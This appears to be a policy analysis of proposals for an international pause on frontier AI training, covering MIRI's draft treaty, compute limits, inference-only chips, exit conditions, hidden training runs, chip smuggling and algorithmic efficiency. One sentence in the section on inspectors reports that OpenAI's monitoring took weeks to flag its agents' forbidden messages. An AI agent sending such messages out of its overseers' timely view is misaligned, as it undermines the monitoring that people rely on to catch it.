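| Finke's recommendation | Training above a FLOP limit | NATO members and China | A fixed first period | Conditions that a new organization sets, or withdrawal |

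These designs describe agreements that might work if governments wanted them, but they are not evidence that governments will adopt them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own draft does not exist yet.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times the limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. People could keep using both models, but the draft would forbid repeating either training run. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

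The draft also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The chip rule therefore does little to enforce the lower limit, but it makes the upper one slow to reach with a single hidden cluster.

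The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they let a small training run match the results of a large one. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the restriction partly through interviews, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would also check that approved runs use known methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

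The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. So they want almost every state to join, with sanctions against those that try to build superintelligence. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also considers destroying a violator's infrastructure. Countries outside the council may find that hard to accept, because they would face the threat without a say in its use.

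The agreement would come in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Even people who doubt the case for a slowdown support some early steps. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. But a slow start gives AI chips more time to spread, which makes them harder to track.

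Scher and colleagues give no end date for their proposed restrictions. They list possible conditions for lifting them, including years of success in alignment research, expert consensus that the alignment methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

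Some researchers expect AI to do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. How long a pause needs to be depends largely on this unresolved question.

The monitoring body's power to track chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the current path is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without a halt. For readers who doubt that, the surveillance powers are the more immediate danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides and oppose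 any regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies with read-only access to code, messages and computing records, so that they could see violations without being able to run the companies' systems. But each country would have to let its main rival's inspectors read its leading companies' secrets.

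### Plan A

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan describes a pause in which training continues only in audited clusters. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and both sides make their research transparent.

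The pause comes six years after the agreement, so the agreement must first succeed in slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project gives an example in its proposals for US law, supposing that AI would need 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts. If AI automated all coding in 2029, Plan A would have to slow development enough for that progress to take six years instead.

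Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop training much earlier. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so training should stop before anyone builds a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth more late in development, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research.

A late pause probably needs much more intrusive inspection. AI at the level of top experts could keep improving algorithms through inference alone, so a ban on training would not stop AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inference needs relatively few chips. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor nearly every significant cluster and check what people were asking the models to do. Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months for which cooperation is worthwhile in Gan's main example, although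 limits on chips would extend that period.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly, have dismissed the plan's warnings about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people have to avoid AI's risks to benefit from the growth it could bring. The 2040 restart supports his claim that he doesn't oppose growth, because the plan postpones those benefits rather than giving them up.

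### Options for American companies

The August options apply if the US government acts before it has an agreement with China. The first is the broad temporary pause, with all computing power reserved for outside customers. The AI Futures Project calls this a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume. The group acknowledges that companies might generate training data in advance and that their staff could keep making inference more efficient.

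A pause of this kind would also leave no computing power for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares it with a variant in which companies move the computing power they used for capabilities research to safety research. The AI Futures Project would like a pause to allow safety research if possible, but says regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research.

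The second option avoids much of that problem by requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would be funding research that its rivals could also use. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

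Under the third option, companies would have to wait nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research, compared with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The fourth would directly cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors, at 1% a month in the example given. With three companies at the cap, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls such a threshold "enormously high", but its example puts the risk of a full-speed race at 75%.

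The risk cap is the most direct limit on risk, but it is also the easiest option to abuse. Assessors would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never happened while companies pressed them for low figures. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed computing shares are cruder but treat every company alike, and the AI Futures Project recommends trying the simpler options first.

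A pause by the United States alone has an informal deadline of about a year, the time a follower would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project argues that US limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Gan's simulations account for this effect, but they still find that if the follower keeps racing, both the risk cap and the delay on research models raise the overall risk of catastrophe, even though they lower the risk from the leader.

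### The hardwired pause

In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explain the October proposal, which they wrote with colleagues from several universities. Under the proposal, inference-only chips would replace today's training chips. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, so even a large number of them could not train a new frontier model efficiently. Manufacturers could also make chips that run only approved models.

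One option is to build a model's weights into the chip itself. Such chips already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits one of them, the Taalas HC1, with ten times the performance of a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. Chips with built-in weights are a risky investment today because a newer model can soon make them obsolete, but a long pause would make them more attractive.

The transition to inference-only chips is the difficult part. Governments would have to find and register most existing training chips and check how their owners used them until the new chips could take over. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states that do not trust such checks may have to switch the training chips off, which would also end inference on them. Inference-only chips could eventually prevent that loss, but not during the first years, when the old chips would still do most of the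 computing.

Reinforcement learning could be a loophole, because much of it is inference. A cheater might run the model's attempts at tasks on legal inference chips and need only a smaller hidden stock of training chips to update it. Building the weights into the inference chips would make this harder, since those chips could not run the updated model.

In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday estimate that a pause could last a decade or more. The estimate assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and can verify that the other has done so, so it doesn't cover how likely they are to start one. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though cyberattacks that crippled critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable.

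Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they already use. The hardwired pause could create a similar delay without that loss, if engineers can make chips that are good at inference and remain useless for training.

A long pause would still have economic costs. The companies with approved models could become protected monopolists, as Mint acknowledges, so governments would have to regulate them. Scientists would also lose access to training chips. The designers propose internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use those chips for declared, transparent projects. But the preserves would also be the obvious places to restart frontier training, which makes control over them valuable.

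### How a pause could end

Finke finds that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed lists conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out how one country can leave. Similarly, *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that AI rules almost entirely neglect how to restart a system after a forced stop. A pause on frontier AI needs clearer conditions for ending because its members would forgo large economic benefits. Without such conditions, some governments may refuse to sign, and a government that does sign may cheat if it later feels trapped.

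A fixed end date is the easiest exit condition to verify. But the date can arrive before anyone has solved the safety problems, and developers who expect no extension can prepare for it. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have 64 times as much by the end of a three-year pause. A conference could vote on an extension, but companies would then know when and where to lobby.

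A safety test ties the end of a pause to the reason for it. At the company level, the test can be fairly simple. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, developers resume work once they meet certain safety thresholds. Testing whether the world is ready for superintelligence is much harder, because nobody yet knows how to measure that. Under MIRI's conditions, years of success with weaker models may not prove much, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems. Skeptics could reject every new result on those grounds, and the pause might never end.

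A narrower test would be easier to judge. Finke suggests that experts could list specific problems to solve, such as proving mathematically that an AI meets stated safety requirements. Companies might then focus on the listed problems and neglect risks not on the list. An overall judgment by an expert council could cover more risks, but governments may disagree with the council about how much weight to give mass unemployment or a loss of control.

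If members vote on when a pause ends, the outcome depends heavily on whether the pause continues or expires by default. Suppose NATO's 32 members and China each had a 95% chance of voting to end a pause, independently of one another. If ending it required unanimity, the chance of ending it would be only 18%. If extending it required unanimity instead, a single government could end it for everyone by voting against extension. A treaty with no provision for ending it comes close to requiring unanimity to end, since international law normally lets such a treaty end only if all parties consent. A council of just the United States and China would reach agreement more easily, but every other member would have to accept its decisions.

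Most governments would also want a right to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the agreement's members and starts building a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. An easy exit makes the pause less stable, because once one major power gives notice, the others have a reason to prepare for a race. Stricter conditions can lead to disputes, as with North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations still does not recognize.

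Finke combines several of these choices. The pause would run for a fixed period. A new organization, founded at the start of the pause, would then specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. He also imagines members raising the training limit in steps, so that they could stop again if a larger run revealed a new danger.

His plan gives researchers time to work out what they can measure, but governments would have to sign before they knew the final conditions. Governments would also need a rule for what happens if the organization cannot agree on conditions. A deadlock would benefit companies that wanted to resume training if the pause then expired, and opponents of AI development if it continued.

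## Hidden training and countries outside the agreement

Frontier training can continue during a halt if a member trains in secret or a country that never joined keeps training. Engineers can estimate how visible a secret run would be, and chip smuggling into China shows how well existing export controls work. There is less evidence on non-members, because nobody has seen how fast they progress without a leader to follow.

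### The size of a secret run

Mint estimates that a run well beyond the frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and simple arithmetic supports this. Based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a run ten times that size would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would take 500,000 H100 chips about 290 days at 40% of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip.

A large training site's power use is the hardest thing to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), so 500,000 would need about 650 MW, roughly as much as half a million American homes. Such a site needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Even a remote site with its own diesel generators would attract attention, because powering 200,000 chips would take about 20 tank trucks of fuel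 a day, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

Smaller sites are much harder to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much harder. The table lists its estimates and adds the largest training run each site could finish in 290 days, using the same assumptions about chip speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Largest run in 290 days | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides the site |
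|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | No distinctive outward signs | Very unlikely to be visible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Hard to tell from other buildings | Very hard to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Mostly detectable | Monitors could miss it |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |

The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

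Whether monitors can catch a violation therefore depends heavily on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with fixed limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding the lowest limit within 290 days takes 100 chips, while exceeding the highest takes 100,000. But a cheater with a small site would remain well behind, since 10,000 chips could complete only a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training in 290 days.

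Better algorithms will erode this protection. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 after about two years at the slowest rate, or after seven months at the fastest. A ban on research into better algorithms could slow the decline, but research would be harder to monitor than chips.

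### Following the chips

Governments can also count chips, because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, and the machines rely on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

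Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the total.

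Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work on the count, which gives a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under five months. The count alone therefore can't rule out a secret frontier run, although somebody would first have to gather chips from many owners in one place.

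An agreement that tracked every new chip would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. That would remove the main reason Gan's agreements become less stable over time.

A secret program also needs researchers, and few can advance the frontier. *The Closing Window* argues that a government would therefore struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Barnett and colleagues rate whistleblowers, espionage, inspections and shipment tracking as technically ready to use, and give their lowest rating to chips that report their own location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also decide where to look by using the records of companies that supply other specialized equipment for data centers.

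Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site, there would be a 78% chance that at least one found it. Real methods are not fully independent, because a government that hides a site will try to defeat all of them. But deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection, and in Gan's main example a 32% chance of detection in time is enough.

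Two gaps remain. Governments may keep AI chips at military sites and refuse to let a rival inspect those sites, even if no forbidden training happens there. A company could also train on chips it has declared for inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes possible technical checks on such use, but its author knew of no prototype good enough to give confidence that the checks would slow training substantially.

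### Inspectors inside the companies

In August 2026, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposed in AI Frontiers to place American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies. Under the plan, which they call "whole-lab inspection", the inspectors would read company records, visit data centers and question employees. The plan would not have to wait for better technology.

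Choussat and Khoja argue that companies already collect most of the necessary information. Many record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they log experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing power and have AI agents search the remaining records for possible violations. Inspectors could also enforce rules that satellites cannot check, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or which skills a company may improve through post-training.

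This should work well against a large run, which would occupy much of a company's hardware for months. Small violations would be harder to catch. In 2026 even OpenAI's own monitoring took weeks to flag its agents' forbidden messages. Inspectors from a rival country would know the systems less well, though they would have more reason to look for violations.

The main objection to inspectors is that neither government would let them in. Choussat and Khoja reply that trade secrets already leak through espionage, publications and employees who change jobs, so inspections would do less harm than people fear. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades. *The Closing Window* cites the same nuclear precedent but considers world leaders unlikely to accept such intrusive checks on AI today.

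The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because reading a company's code may teach an inspector exactly how to train a better model, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one. The United States would also reveal more than China because American companies lead, and China could use what its inspectors had learned if the pause collapsed. Inspectors who visited only data centers would learn less, but they could not enforce detailed rules on research.

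Choussat and Khoja think that if a country refused inspectors, its rival could slow it down through export controls, cyberattacks or sabotage of chip suppliers. But this coercion could wreck the trust a joint pause needs. Even a country that accepted inspectors could hide a project outside the inspected companies, so inspectors would still need a reliable count of chips.

### What chip smuggling shows

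The best observed evidence of leakage comes from the US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. If they were all in one cluster, these chips could finish the run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. But the chips went to many buyers, and some sellers handle only dozens a month.

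Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by starting with public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusting for false claims and undetected smuggling. This method's result, 530,000, depends most on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of the trade, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second method, based on the number of Chinese sellers and their sales, gave 700,000.

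A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated 452,000. The two totals are fairly close but not independent, because both rely on the same study of smuggling in 2024.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The chip count showed that about 50,000 were missing, but not where they had gone.

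In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that restricted Nvidia chips were in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed and its founder, Alice Huang (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, The Straits Times). Chinese companies had listed the hardware in loan documents, including a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, another Blackwell server and 32 servers with older H200 chips. Nvidia's chief executive had said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

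Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the hardware to Shanghai, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The documents cover only a tiny part of a site that local media say could hold 800,000 servers. They show that restricted chips reached the site, but not that anyone trained a frontier model there.

Bloomberg identified the rack by entering its serial number in a public warranty database. Ordinary paperwork can therefore expose equipment that customs officers missed, but discovery may take a long time. One company had described its Blackwell server in loan documents in late 2025, about a year before the report. In Gan's main example, a cheating follower needs at most 12 months to catch up, so a discovery this slow would come too late.

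Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in corresponding exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips.

Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating under a joint pause. The United States enforces its ban largely without Chinese help, and selling the banned chips is legal inside China. Under a joint pause, Chinese authorities would have agreed to help enforce the rules, though they might also break them themselves. A secret training run would also have to stay hidden for months, while a smuggler needs to avoid notice only when moving the chips. The smuggling estimates therefore probably make a secret run look more likely to succeed than it is, but they are a good reason to expect that a chip census would miss hundreds of thousands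 of chips.

### Who could keep training

If the United States and its allies stopped, China would be the only country able to train near the frontier soon. Its developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 2.7 million H100s based on supply and 2.8 million based on demand, though the demand figure involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's percentages imply a world total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, so China had roughly an eighth or less. China's total is enough for a frontier run, but many companies share the chips and already use them for other work.

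The allies could also restrict much of this supply. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, leading Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. Many rent them from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's November rules against this practice gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain a license by proving that their users were not restricted companies. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It is unclear whether the halt is temporary.

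Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* was written when Huawei was aiming to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It reports that the supply was split among many developers and the chips were prone to defects, and concludes that large-scale training on them is much harder but not impossible. A long halt would give Chinese manufacturers time to improve them.

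If China joined the halt, no remaining country would have a comparable combination of chips, researchers and experience. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and are building data centers, but they depend on chips from companies inside the coalition. They could recruit researchers from countries that had stopped and start from models whose weights anyone can download. MIRI's drafters think others might need a couple of years to catch up, but that time could shrink if governments wait, because the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

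### A follower with nobody to copy

Chinese and open-weight models are close behind the frontier. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts it at 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months for Chinese models. Comparisons of released models may understate the gap because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

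These figures apply to a follower that can learn from a leader by reading its research, hiring its staff, stealing its methods or training on its models' answers. The follower also learns which expensive ideas work without funding the failed experiments. Without these shortcuts, as in Gan's model, it may need much longer than four months to close a four-month gap.

The table shows how much this matters if the United States and its allies halt while China continues. It uses the simple version of Gan's model, in which China's own research runs at a constant speed. Leakage here means only progress beyond the frontier at the time of the halt. Each cell gives the figure for a one-year halt, then a two-year halt.

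| China's lag at the start | No progress from copying | Half from copying | Four-fifths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67%, 83% | 27%, 38% | 7%, 13% |
| 7 months | 42%, 71% | 10%, 30% | 0%, 8% |
| 12 months | 0%, 50% | 0%, 15% | 0%, 0% |

The first column is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes China could match the normal American pace with perhaps an eighth of the world's chips. The last column may be too optimistic, since Chinese researchers have made important advances of their own and would work harder on new ideas if they had nobody to follow. Tighter chip controls would reduce leakage in every column.

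Low leakage might not reassure the US government. If China started seven months behind and half of its progress came from copying, it would overtake the United States in the tenth month, even though leakage over the year would be only 10%.

### Leakage under different coalitions

Leakage is almost complete if only one American company halts. If the United States and its allies all stopped for a year, the middle column suggests leakage of up to about a quarter, and more in a longer halt. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, so the table is a guide to what matters, not a forecast.

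A halt that included both the United States and China would leak very little through other countries for the first year or two. After that, the coalition would need to control chip sales or persuade more countries to join. If a third country caught up after two years and then advanced at the normal pace, a five-year halt would leak three of its five years, or 60%.

Secret training would then be the larger danger at first. If there were a 10% chance that someone would secretly keep advancing the frontier at half the normal pace, this would add 5% of the normal pace to expected leakage. Both inputs are invented, and no public data can replace them. Monitors would very likely notice a site with 500,000 chips, but they would be much less likely to notice a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000, which may be enough for a frontier run within a few years.

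Some evidence about how much followers rely on copying may emerge even without a pause. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models, which gives followers less to learn from. If other American companies did the same and Chinese progress slowed over the following year, copying would look more important. But the new chip rules could also slow Chinese developers, which would make it harder to identify the cause.

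## Progress below the training limit

Developers can openly make AI more capable during a halt. Finke expects AI to keep improving even if training runs are capped below the size companies commonly use, because data and algorithms will keep getting better. How long a cap stays useful depends on how fast they improve, and estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### What developers could still do

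Developers can most directly make progress below the limit by improving their training methods or datasets. If a new way of filtering training data lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computation, a run at the limit achieves what used to take a run three times as large.

Developers can also apply more reinforcement learning to the models they already have, which can produce large gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with fixed limits, and only MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate cap on post-training, at 10²³ FLOP. Another requires a license for changes that make a model more capable, and the remaining two have no separate rule for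 post-training.

A trained model also does better with more computation at inference, for example to write out a longer chain of reasoning. A training limit does not cap these gains, but each further gain of the same size typically takes several times as much computation as the last, so cost eventually limits them.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes even less computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. During a halt, distillation could bring many small developers close to the best existing model, but copying alone would not take them past it.

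AI systems may also take over more of the research, which they can do through inference. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter, thinks a shortage of computing power would slow it more. He still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in one year. At that rate, within five months a training run could match today's best model with a hundredth of the computation.

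### Estimates of efficiency gains

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training computation a given capability requires each year. Most of these figures also include gains from better data.

The best-known figure, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others. The paper starts with a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters and amount of training data. It then treats newer models as if they had more parameters and data than they do, and estimates how much more would explain their results. The paper's data cover pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the figure leaves out the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

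Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. On that scale, a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

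The estimate of *k* is weak because it is based on just three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two families imply gains of 4x to 5x a year, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20x, and Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Their full range is from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, Scher identified the models that had reached it with the least computation so far, and calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x. He forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2x and 200x.

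Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* appeared in full on LessWrong, where a critic took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two inefficient models were driving the result. When Scher removed those models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic then accepted that 3x was too low for catch-up progress and forecast about 13x over the year to September 2026.

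The newest and lowest estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models from scratch with each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose by 1.57x a year. Over the whole period, better data alone gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The estimate probably understates progress at the frontier, because the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, the tests were fairly easy, and the experiment left out post-training and AI-generated data.

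*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also emphasizes data, contrasting Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which learned from large amounts of synthetic math and code aimed at the usual tests. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect better preparation for those tests. Similar estimates also may not support each other, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of about 3x to 4x a year, but one describes the computation needed for training and another comes from the falling price of using models.

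### When a capped run catches up

If the limit is one hundredth of the computation used to train today's best model, a run at the limit matches that model once training efficiency has risen a hundredfold. This takes ln 100 / ln *r* years if efficiency rises by a factor of *r* each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years until a capped run matches today's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
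| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 10.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a combined scale | 6x | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10x | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 1.1 |

The catch-up figures fit this calculation best, because developers would be trying to match a model that already exists and could train on its outputs. They would lose that help once they caught up, so further progress would probably be slower. By these figures, the limit would keep newly trained models behind today's best for one to two years. Companies could meanwhile improve today's best model through post-training and longer reasoning, unless the agreement restricted those too.

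### Whether a halt would slow these gains

Past estimates of efficiency gains come from a period when the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold each year. A pause would end that growth for the largest runs, and some of the efficiency gains might also stop.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains had come from. Most of the improvements they tried were small and together reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Two others bring larger reductions as training runs grow: a better balance between model size and data, and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times less at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the reduction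 from the switch is a factor of about 350. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

If run sizes stopped growing, developers would no longer get the extra savings from applying old ideas at a larger scale. They might also overlook new ideas that help only above the limit. It is also common to overrate an idea because it works in small runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Without large runs, researchers would struggle to tell which ideas work. If a halt cut progress in half on a logarithmic scale, every time in the table would double, and at 6x a capped run would need 5.1 years to catch up instead of 2.6.

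The evidence for such a slowdown is thin. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for large runs are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out innovations after 2023. Ho notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

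A developer under the cap would also keep most of the gains already made. One hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 400 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. Transformers would still work very well at that scale, so the slowdown would mainly affect future ideas.

Many new ideas need little computation to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even the strict hardware rules in MIRI's draft treaty would allow this work. Researchers could also save untested ideas during a halt and try them at scale afterward, which would recover some of the lost time.

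### The smallest run an authority can police

To hold capabilities constant, an authority would have to lower the limit each year by the same factor that efficiency rises. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement methods can stop working below a certain size. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. Inspectors can carry out the first two even under a low limit, because they follow each chip individually. Finding undeclared chips becomes much harder at sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s.

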